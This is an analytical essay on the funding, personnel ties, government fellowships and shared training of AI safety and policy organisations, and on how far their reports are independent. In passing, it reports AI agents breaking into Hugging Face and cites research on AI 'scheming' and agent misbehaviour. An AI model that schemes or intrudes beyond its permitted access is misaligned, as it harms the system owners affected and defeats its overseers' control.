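If the forecasts are right, funding is becoming less concentrated even as the largest funder more than doubles its giving. Much of the change comes from the OpenAI Foundation. Without it, funding in 2026 would be as concentrated as if it came from 2.1 equal-sized funders. Reliance on the value of OpenAI would therefore replace some of the field's reliance on one couple's fortune.

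The result also depends on which funders are counted as part of the field. If Humanity AI's ten foundations each gave $10 million in 2026, including them would raise the equivalent number of funders from 2.6 to about 3. A proper index for policy groups can't be calculated by anyone outside those groups, because it would require data on all their donors, including those not named in tax returns.

An organisation's own budget matters more to it than the field's average. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* calculates that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, received nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. An organisation in that position would have to make deep cuts if one funder left, even if the field had many others.

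### Government money

The compiler of the events database concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. He lists $159 million for the British government's AI safety institute, $74 million from ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, and $36.5 million from Canada. The US National Science Foundation and Australia add about $20 million each. These total about $309 million, out of $764 million in itemised funding from all sources since 2005.

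The conclusion is inconsistent with Coefficient Giving's own figures. The database lists $335 million from all sources from 2024 to mid-2026, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. The compiler counted only individual grants that he could document and left out funders' yearly totals to avoid counting money twice. That rule is sensible, but it excludes a large part of philanthropy. His government figures may also be too low, since he could have missed the budgets of some public bodies.

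The two kinds of money also pay for different things. Much of the British institute's budget pays for its own staff and technical research. The American programme isn't purely public, because the National Science Foundation ran it jointly with Open Philanthropy. Governments have become major funders of work on AI safety, but they are probably still minor funders of independent think tanks. That may benefit organisations whose job includes criticising governments.

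### Money from companies and investors

AI companies and their investors both fund policy work. OpenAI's 14 policy grants support projects on economic opportunity and on society's resilience to AI. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and also funds many groups that want strict limits on AI. An investor's money can therefore support rules that would burden a company the investor has backed.

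Gifts to think tanks that oppose regulation are harder to document. A venture capital firm with large AI holdings can support such a group without either disclosing it. The lack of a public record is therefore weak evidence that a think tank takes no industry money, whatever its position on regulation. A written policy against taking such money, like the one at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is better evidence.

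Research on "regulatory capture" examines how industry money and access affect policy. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that capture requires industry to influence policymakers and the resulting policy to go against the public interest. They interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about how AI companies influence policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering the discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research that policymakers later rely on.

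Wei and colleagues treat think tanks as an indirect channel through which a company influences researchers, who then influence officials. The remedies they propose include research funding that doesn't come from industry, careers outside industry, and access to computing power and data for academics. The study's interviews show which routes of influence worry informed people, but they don't measure how often a gift changes a report. Under the study's definition, a gift that changed a report but no policy would not count as capture.

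Capture can also lead to more regulation. In the older economic theory, established companies favour strict rules, such as licences, because new competitors cannot afford to comply. Opponents of AI regulation often accuse the leading AI companies of this. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, including statements by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has its own money at stake. The interviewed experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none.

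*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and applied it to 100 news articles about four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 cases. The most common types included the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and companies' breaches or disputed readings of existing law. The count depends on what journalists chose to report, and it includes arguments that a think tank might make sincerely without any company's money. It is therefore better evidence of how common an argument is than of who paid for it.

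Election spending is separate from grants. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Dark money groups spend on elections without naming their donors. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that gave. The total exceeds Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for all of 2024. This spending matters to think tanks because a legislator may weigh a policy brief against the prospect of an expensive campaign.

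### Whether money shapes conclusions

Critics of the field's funding usually argue that donors shape it through which groups they choose to fund, and rarely claim that donors dictate findings. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* takes this argument from a March 2026 essay, which describes a cycle. People who worry about AI join AI companies and grow rich from their shares. They give part of that wealth to AI safety, often on the advice of people with similar views, and some of it goes to organisations that assess those same companies. In this account, groups whose work is compatible with the companies' plans receive more money than groups that want to stop those plans, even if nobody orders it.

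Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Coefficient Giving helped to start Redwood and still funds it, and expects a wave of new donations if the AI companies' share sales go well. Stan's argument is stronger for future scrutiny than for the Redwood investigation, because Coefficient Giving's money still comes mostly from Tuna and Moskovitz.

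Direct evidence that money has changed conclusions is scarce. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research as saying there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He may well be right, but Coefficient Giving declined his $1 million request, and rejected applicants often think poorly of the funder. SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, is a more interesting case. Its main funder is Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher advises it. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The ranking alone can't show whether Anthropic's position reflects the funder's interests or the company's practices.

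Reports can match a funder's opinions even if the funder never reads them, because researchers who already think advanced AI could be catastrophic apply to funders who agree. This explanation is convincing for organisations and people whose views predate their grants, but less convincing when a funder helps to design the organisation. Coefficient Giving considers it part of its job to help create organisations that it thinks should exist, and it has started a programme to find founders for them. In his letter, Berger himself warned against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

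Defenders also reply that much of the work would not exist without these funders, which is very likely true. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists took the subject seriously. In 2019 it made its first grant to what became the MATS fellowship, giving $250,000 to what was then a student side project. The programme now trains around 100 people at a time. CSET might not exist without these funders either, at least in its present form.

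This reply does not address the objection that a funder can make good work possible and still tilt the debate, by paying for many people to study one problem and few to study another. Even if every report were honest, legislators would hear more about the well-funded problem. The two Humanity AI grants to AI Now total $2.5 million, compared with $68 million for Epoch AI. Larger donations from people who care about workers or civil rights would correct that imbalance, whereas asking existing grantees to be more independent would not.

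The simplest way to tell whether a funder influenced a group or just shared its opinions is to compare what the group published before and after its first large grant. Its positions should stay about the same if the funder only chose people who already agreed with it, but drift towards the funder's if the money influenced them. New organisations have no earlier reports, so a researcher would have to use the founders' previous writing.

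Work published after a sudden loss of funding could also show whether grantees had been holding anything back. The FTX Future Fund made at least $18.7 million in identifiable AI safety grants in 2022 before FTX collapsed, and its grantees lost that support for reasons unrelated to their conclusions. Their later work would be a weak test, though, because many of them would have turned next to Open Philanthropy, which had a similar outlook.

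Funders could make a stronger test possible by releasing their application records. Some applicants near the funding cutoff received money and others did not, often for small reasons. Comparing what the two sets of applicants wrote over the next few years would show much more than comparing grantees with everyone else, provided that enough of the rejected applicants survived to write anything.

The March 2026 essay proposed a test that needs no private files. If the selection argument is right, organisations that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly over five years than the field as a whole. Slow growth could also mean that a group does poor work or makes demands that no legislature would accept, so the test should compare groups of similar age, size and reputation. Coefficient Giving's database has many of the grant amounts, but someone would have to read the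 groups' reports to record which groups called for binding limits.

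## What shared staff, boards and training show about independence

Two organisations can have different donors and still depend on the same people. One person may sit on both boards, or most researchers at both may have come through the same training programme. Grant records would not show either of these connections. A person who works for, advises or sits on the board of two organisations creates an interlock between them. Outsiders can map interlocks because many organisations publish their staff and board lists.

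### How to map the ties

The mapper lists the people and the organisations, marks who serves where, and draws a tie between two organisations wherever one person serves both. Here is an invented example:

| Person | Think tank | Centre | Foundation | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Staff | Board | | |
| Omar | Board | | Staff | |
| Petra | Adviser | | Board | |
| Sam | | Adviser | | Staff |

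Ruth ties the think tank to the centre, Omar and Petra both tie the think tank to the foundation, and Sam ties the centre to the company. These four interlocks connect three of the six possible pairs of organisations, so the network's density (the share of possible pairs with a tie) is 0.5. Nobody serves both the foundation and the company, but the two are linked indirectly through the think tank and the centre.

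In a field with hundreds of people, a computer can do the counting. Let xₚᵢ be 1 if person p serves organisation i, and 0 if not. Then:

interlocks between i and j = Σₚ xₚᵢ xₚⱼ

A person adds 1 to this sum only by serving both organisations.

One person can dominate the result, because someone who serves k organisations creates k(k − 1)/2 interlocks. The man the MATS contractor found in senior positions at four organisations would alone create six, enough to join every pair in the example. A map should therefore give both the number of ties and the number of people who create them.

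The mapper also has to decide whether former jobs count. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that assess AI systems, and both AI companies and charities linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley used to advise OpenAI on policy, was a research fellow at CSET, ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. If he has left all those posts, he creates no interlocks under the strict definition, but counting former posts would give ten interlocks among five organisations.

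Bak-Coleman doubts that the public can trust evaluators with so many ties to the industry, and asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. The question is fair, but he has no comparison group. People in any small technical field move between the same few employers, so a map of the ties among nuclear engineers or cancer researchers might look just as crowded.

A personnel link between two organisations proves that information and persuasion could easily pass between them, but not that any did, or in which direction. A former OpenAI employee on an evaluator's board might go easy on the company, or might know where to look for its faults. The roles also differ in power, since a board can usually dismiss the organisation's director, while an adviser may only join a call twice a year.

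A map of ties would miss some of the most important ones. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's independence standard because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company next year has a stronger reason to please it than one who left it five years ago. He also objects that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, but an evaluator could meet that condition while relying on grants from someone who does.

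### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

The best-known reporting on shared staff is about fellows who work in government offices while a nonprofit pays their salaries. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows this.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the evidence for Fortune. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, a senior member of a committee that had just produced plans to license AI, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the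 Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

Critics of the programme cited by Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain companies immediately. The placements are good evidence of access, but Lazzaro gives no example of a provision a fellow wrote or blocked, and quotes no reply from Open Philanthropy or the fellows.

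Politico ran a similar story that December about the technology companies. According to The Asia Business Daily's summary, *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, Microsoft, Google and others were indirectly helping to pay congressional AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society. The law firm Akin Gump had already described the six fellows in *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). Their previous employers included universities, federal agencies, Microsoft, Meta and Google, and they went to work for five senators and the Senate Banking Committee.

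Heinrich and Rounds appear in both stories, so their offices apparently had a fellow from each programme at the same time. The programmes also drew on some of the same employers. Wagstaff (2026), a former AAAS fellow who advised Senator Mark Kelly, lists a colleague from GovAI in the cohort, alongside people who had worked at Google, Microsoft and Meta. A fellow's funder is therefore a poor guide to the fellow's background. A researcher from an AI governance think tank joined the programme with company funding, and someone from OpenAI joined the one with Open Philanthropy funding.

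The practice is older than either programme. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) recounts a Politico report that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff at the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service now runs one of the main fellowships, and Open Philanthropy was its first funder. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation have also taken fellows. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes both used to work at CSET.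 Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and later ran RAND, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. If he was at RAND at the time, his role created an interlock between the two organisations.

The article's main example of influence is export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. One fellow worked in favour of them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the agency that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The fellowship is a plausible route of influence, but there is no evidence that anyone used it, and Banks could have reached the same position from ordinary concern about China.

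Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, told the newspaper that the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress and called this a conflict of interest. The export control example does not fit this charge well, because the industry has no single interest in such controls for a fellow to serve. They reduce the chipmaker Nvidia's sales but may benefit American companies that buy chips.

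Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. It also says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. A source close to Horizon added that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against burdensome AI regulation. These replies answer the accusation that Horizon gives orders, but they don't settle whether the applicants it attracts or the subjects it teaches lean one way.

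RAND admits that it helped with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but accounts differ on how much it contributed. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee cites Politico's report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. RAND's spokesperson said RAND made initial recommendations for some provisions.

### The claim that Anthropic's allies back its critics' groups

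In September 2026 the Washington Examiner reported that allies of Anthropic back "independent" groups that warn the public about AI (Crozier, 2026). It is well established that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the most influential donors to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic, as the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports. Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving declined to comment to the Inquirer.

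An "ally" of Anthropic can be a current shareholder, a former investor or someone who merely agrees with the company. Investing in Anthropic may give a donor a motive, but the grants alone don't show that the company had any say in what the recipients published.

The earlier Washington Examiner story *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* looked at the Tarbell Center, which pays journalists to cover AI in other organisations' newsrooms. The Future of Life Institute pays part of Tarbell's costs, so it is linked to those newsrooms through Tarbell and its fellows. NBC disclosed the institute's funding when it ran a fellow's work. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that neither funders nor Tarbell had any control over what fellows wrote.

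The Future of Life Institute is hardly an ally of Anthropic now. In November 2026 its chair, Max Tegmark, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using talk of safety to win over investors, employees and the public. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds, also signed it. The Center for AI Safety, which has also received large grants from Coefficient Giving, announced its support for the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

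A funder's investment in Anthropic evidently didn't stop these people from attacking the company in public. Fortune (2025) reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to make national law through California. Open disagreement within that supposed complex about Anthropic, its most prominent company, is a problem for his accusation. But many people in it still share the belief that AI might escape human control, and their disagreement over Anthropic doesn't show whether they tested that belief independently.

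### Ties among opponents of regulation

The campaign against AI regulation has a dense network of its own. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, an article in a newsletter about AI policy, traces much of it to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. These are the main people it names:

| Person | Role in the AI campaign | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Zac Moffatt | Runs Leading the Future | Co-founded Targeted Victory; has a senior post at its parent company |
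| Josh Vlasto | Runs Leading the Future | Speaks for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network |
| Nathan Leamer | Runs Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit | Former vice president at Targeted Victory; runs a project within American Resolve, another nonprofit |
| Jill Barclay | Legal president of Build American AI | Former managing director at Targeted Victory |
| Josh Arnold | Lobbies on AI for Andreessen Horowitz | Former executive at Targeted Victory |

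Moffatt, Vlasto and Leamer each link organisations through positions they hold now. Barclay and Arnold count as links only if former jobs are included, as Hedley's is on Bak-Coleman's map. A critic who counts former jobs for safety groups should count them here too.

These are mostly campaign organisations, and people don't expect a super PAC to be independent of its backers. Sharing staff or board members does more damage to a think tank, because readers may rely on its claim that it reached its conclusions independently. Journalists seem to have mapped the industry's campaign groups in much more detail than the think tanks that share its views, so this network can't show whether those think tanks are more or less independent than safety groups.

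Industry groups also give congressional aides time with companies. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the ITI Institute, a technology industry nonprofit, flew a dozen aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) used travel disclosures to document visits to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London sponsored by the Innovative Future Collective, a group with many lobbyists for OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and other companies.

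A fellowship lasts a year or more and a trip lasts only days, so a fellow has far more chance to affect a bill. But the trip's sponsors have a direct financial interest in the outcome, and some of the aides on the Austin trip were already drafting a bill.

### Shared training and ideas

Organisations that share no staff can also make the same mistakes if their employees learned the subject in the same places. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied how this happens in AI safety. The centre describes the research as an investigation of the field's "epistemic culture", roughly a group's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe.

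Their descriptive study analysed four channels through which the community forms and spreads its ideas: online community-building, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Community-building includes career advice as well as web forums. Their opening example is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, founder of the Future of Humanity Institute, and follows the forums. The student then takes a job working on language models at a technology company and still reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings.

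Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Its recruitment and research reinforce each other. Members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and from there they keep bringing their ideas into public debate. Money from the FTX Future Fund helped the community grow in 2022, and its influence outlasted the fund.

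The study describes only this one community in depth, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, economics, where researchers also share training, journals and assumptions. Nor does a common culture make the community's beliefs false. The study is useful for judging policy reports because it explains how ten organisations with separate boards could still reach a conclusion through the same reasoning.

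Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives more concrete examples. A founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, came from leading AI companies, and METR has also hired people from Coefficient Giving and Longview. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI testing body. He is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Marriages and friendships don't appear on staff pages, so a map of shared staff and board members would miss some of the closest ties in the field.

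The article mainly criticises the lack of outside checks on the work. Many safety researchers publish on their own websites or forums because conferences are slow. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked people outside universities why they avoided academic publication. One reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The article also cites a paper on "scheming", when an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that a small, overlapping set of researchers who already expected rogue AI might read too much into their results, as scientists who taught language to apes did fifty years earlier.

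Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses. A reader might discount its investigation of the industry's network for that reason. The funding is a weaker reason to dismiss its criticism of AI safety, which is its funder's own field.

The separation between AI safety and AI ethics is another sign of how closed each field is. AI ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety. They used an AI model to give nearly every paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how much it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. A paper that never addressed the other field scored 1 for engagement, and one that cited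 it only in passing scored 2.

The study classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 looked for common problems and 32 attacked the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberate, but a score based on the text can't show whether researchers ignored the other field on purpose or because it was irrelevant to their paper. A paper about measuring bias in hiring software, for example, has no particular need to discuss rogue AI, so the 95.4% may overstate deliberate disengagement.

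They scored the text rather than counting citations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also avoids citations, which it treats as noisy evidence that one researcher has absorbed another's ideas, and maps co-authorship instead. It leaves out everyone with only one paper because the network would otherwise be too sparse to analyse. This removes 78% of authors, so the map covers repeat authors in each field and gives little information about newcomers.

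### What agreement between tied organisations is worth

Overlap matters to a reader because ten reports that agree are less convincing if their authors were likely to make the same mistake. Suppose n reports each estimate the same quantity, such as the cost of a testing rule. Their errors have variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The average of the reports then has an error variance of

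σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent reports would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the n reports are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten reports and r = 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation r | What 10 reports are worth | What 100 reports are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
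| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As the number of reports grows, the number of independent reports they are worth approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of reports can be worth more than two independent ones. Going from five such reports to ten adds only about 0.15 of an independent report, while one report from a group whose errors are unrelated adds a whole one. A legislator's aide with time for one more report should look for a competent author from outside the network.

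In the formula, r is the correlation between organisations' errors, which can't be inferred from how often they agree. Ten engineers who all say that a bridge is unsafe may agree because it is unsafe. Nobody seems to have measured r for AI policy reports, and the value of 0.5 is only an illustration. r probably varies by subject. Groups with the same training might make similar errors about when AI will match human experts but unrelated ones about how many inspectors an agency needs.

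Researchers could estimate r from forecasts, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. They would collect dated predictions from many organisations, calculate the errors and check whether pairs of organisations with interlocks or shared training erred in the same direction more often than other pairs. Estimating r from recommendations is harder, because there is often no agreed right answer even years later.

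The indirect evidence is mixed. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on 17 interviews with safety experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected, as well as disagreement on many important questions. Luke Muehlhauser had found something similar among colleagues at Open Philanthropy in 2021. This suggests that r, the correlation between experts' views, is well below 1 on strategy. But people who disagree about strategy can still share an assumption that none of them questions, and interviews about their disagreements are unlikely to reveal it.

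Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics researchers both worry about poor transparency, results that others can't reproduce and weak governance. Because the two groups rarely engage with each other, their agreement should count for more than another ten safety papers raising the same concerns. The groups are not fully independent, though, because both fields attract people who already suspect that AI companies need more oversight.

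### The case for close ties

The field is young and has few experts, and most people who have trained the most advanced models learned to do it at a handful of companies. An evaluator that refused to hire any of them would have fewer ties to those companies but would probably do worse evaluations. Hiring within the network also saves time. Alex Altair, who recruited for a small research team, told Transformer that applicants he already knew were much easier to vet. Training programmes can bring in new people as well as strengthen existing ties. Applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years and came from far more people than the old network could have contained.

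Government needs the expertise even more. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation describes congressional aides who come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. His think tank runs a fellowship for conservative policy staff and helps run trips to AI companies in San Francisco, so people of different outlooks are using the same methods. An office with nobody who understands AI will rely on briefings from companies.

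Fellowships can fill such a gap quickly. Wagstaff interviewed for the AAAS programme on 15 August 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August. The experts also tend to stay. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished Horizon's programme remained in policy or public service. Horizon's critics object to this because a fellow who stays extends the funder's reach. Whether retention is a benefit depends on the quality and range of the fellows, which a retention rate doesn't measure.

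People also move from government to think tanks. According to Pirate Wires, most of President Biden's senior AI officials have since gone to universities and think tanks, and some to industry. A former official knows which office has which powers and how long a rule takes to write. A think tank needs that knowledge to give advice that government can act on, and it is hard to acquire without creating a tie to government.

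Congress could depend less on outside funders by employing more experts itself. From 1972 until the 1990s it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports under a board with equal numbers from each party. A technology team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken on some of that work and grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but asks why Congress relies on them when it could hire people directly. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, estimates that a modern equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment would cost about $100 million a year. Until Congress pays for one, a member's office can at least take fellows from programmes with different backers, as Heinrich and Rounds apparently did.

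## Judging reports by reading them

Grant records and staff lists can show who paid for a report and where its authors used to work, but someone has to read the report to find out whether an official could act on it.

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group that has since closed, read and judged a handful of AI policy papers in 2025. In his series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argues that the field produces too much abstract research and does too little to present its ideas to politicians. He had a stake in that conclusion, since the first post was partly a fundraiser for CAIP and he uses the series to ask donors to pay for more work of the kind CAIP did. His case is still worth examining closely because he names the papers he objects to, and anyone can read them.

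### Green-Lowe's count

In *We're Not Advertising Enough* (2025), Green-Lowe, writing as Mass Driver, estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time equivalents doing research on AI governance and 55.75 doing advocacy, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He used organisations' websites, and to a lesser extent LinkedIn, and sorted people mainly by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided the time of managers and support staff between research and advocacy according to what their organisation did.

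He left out government employees, technical researchers, most professors, and people who want companies alone to make all decisions about AI. He also left out 22 staff at Epoch AI, because governance didn't seem to be their main subject, and CAIP's own ten staff, who he expected would soon need other jobs. Counting Epoch AI's staff as researchers raises the ratio to 4.0, and counting CAIP's as advocates lowers it to 3.1, so neither change reverses the result.

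Green-Lowe kept his list of names private because some organisations prefer a low profile, though he offered to show it to people with specific questions. Readers therefore couldn't publicly correct individual entries the way they had with McAleese's census.

Job titles don't account for all advocacy, since many researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe allowed for this: if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, and was half as effective at it as a professional, the ratio of research to advocacy would still be almost 3 to 1. At that level of effectiveness, researchers would have to spend 48% of their time on advocacy for the two totals to match, so their briefings probably don't remove the imbalance.

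It is harder to tell whether the imbalance does any harm. Green-Lowe argues that an activity should usually have fewer people supporting it than carrying it out. One surveyor is useful to a crew of 1,000 builders, but a crew of two can't spare anyone to survey full time. Elsewhere in the series, he describes the value of the field's work as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy.

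A small extension of that formula shows what his argument depends on. Suppose Q grows in proportion to rᵅ and P in proportion to aᵝ, where r and a are the numbers of researchers and advocates. The exponents α and β are lower where extra staff add less. For a fixed total staff, Q × P is largest when

r / a = α / β

If quality and power both grow in proportion to staff, α and β are both 1 and the best split is equal, which would mean moving about 73 people from research to advocacy. If α is only 0.5, the best split is two advocates for each researcher. Green-Lowe wants advocates to be the majority, which is best only if research reached diminishing returns well before advocacy. He believes it has, but he doesn't measure the returns to either. The formula also implies that stronger advocacy makes things worse if the ideas are harmful, because Q is then negative.

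The tax limits on lobbying would also constrain such a shift. Much advocacy, such as talking to journalists about AI risks, doesn't count towards these limits, but a field of mostly advocates would probably need more money for organisations that can lobby freely.

### The scale of distance from a decision

Green-Lowe sorts policy work by how many steps separate it from a change in AI companies' incentives.

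| Distance | Kind of work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government action | Passing a law that penalises reckless AI developers |
| 1 | Advocacy | Meeting officials, filing lawsuits, suggesting questions for a hearing |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing bills, treaties or company rules; polls and legal surveys for advocates |
| 3 | Commentary | Assessing someone's proposal, or suggesting an idea for others to draft |
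| 4 | Theory | Classifying risks, forecasting, weighing broad types of policy |

He wanted most of the field to work at distance 1, and perhaps 10% to 20% at distance 2. Because the country had only about 60 advocates, he doubted that anyone should write commentary full time.

Ideas often reach officials by a shorter route than the scale's chain, which runs from theorist to commentator to drafter to advocate to official. IAPS briefs decision-makers directly, and Horizon fellows work inside the offices that draft policy. Green-Lowe replies that researchers tend to overestimate this kind of influence, because a paper with recommendations posted on a website rarely reaches a policymaker. He suggests that researchers ask themselves which officials they spoke to this month and what those officials will now do differently.

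Some research at the far end of the scale is also what advocates most want to bring to meetings. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post from summer 2026 by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, largely agrees with Green-Lowe. He wants at least as many advocates as researchers, perhaps three times as many, and admits that his own organisation does this kind of work. Yet he uses one technical paper, on misbehaviour by AI agents, in all his presentations to policymakers. The paper doesn't draft a law or comment on a bill, but he considers it the best available demonstration that advanced models could be dangerous.

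A document's distance from a decision therefore describes its type fairly well, but it is a poor measure of the document's worth. A badly designed bill two steps from changing companies' behaviour would do more damage than a dull taxonomy four steps away.

### Checking his examples

Green-Lowe says the papers he places at distance 4 are excellent academic research, and objects only that advocates can do little with them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has about six pages of suggestions out of 55. It suggests legal liability for AI developers, for example, but doesn't specify which liability rule to use. A 73-page RAND paper on whether AI could cause human extinction mostly recommends further research.

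He also includes the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.66% over ten years, because he thinks it doesn't bear on any particular AI policy. This seems harsh, since a finance ministry could use the number directly to predict tax revenue.

Another of Green-Lowe's examples is *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025). Evaluations are tests of what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards work. He wrote that the paper was almost entirely disconnected from concrete recommendations and didn't specify which politicians should do what, or when.

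Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to develop tests of AI models. Government institutes can develop them alone, hire experts to help, or fund outside groups, or AI companies can develop the tests themselves. They then apply their criteria to three cases. They conclude that public bodies should develop tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because this could require classified information and extensive access to the model. For tests of cyber misuse, they recommend funding several outside groups and possibly requiring companies to develop tests that others can verify.

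Green-Lowe also asked how the authors would respond if companies chose the tests that suited their marketing. The paper has at least two answers. Governments could publish guidance on which tests they expect, and could require companies to report the tests they develop.

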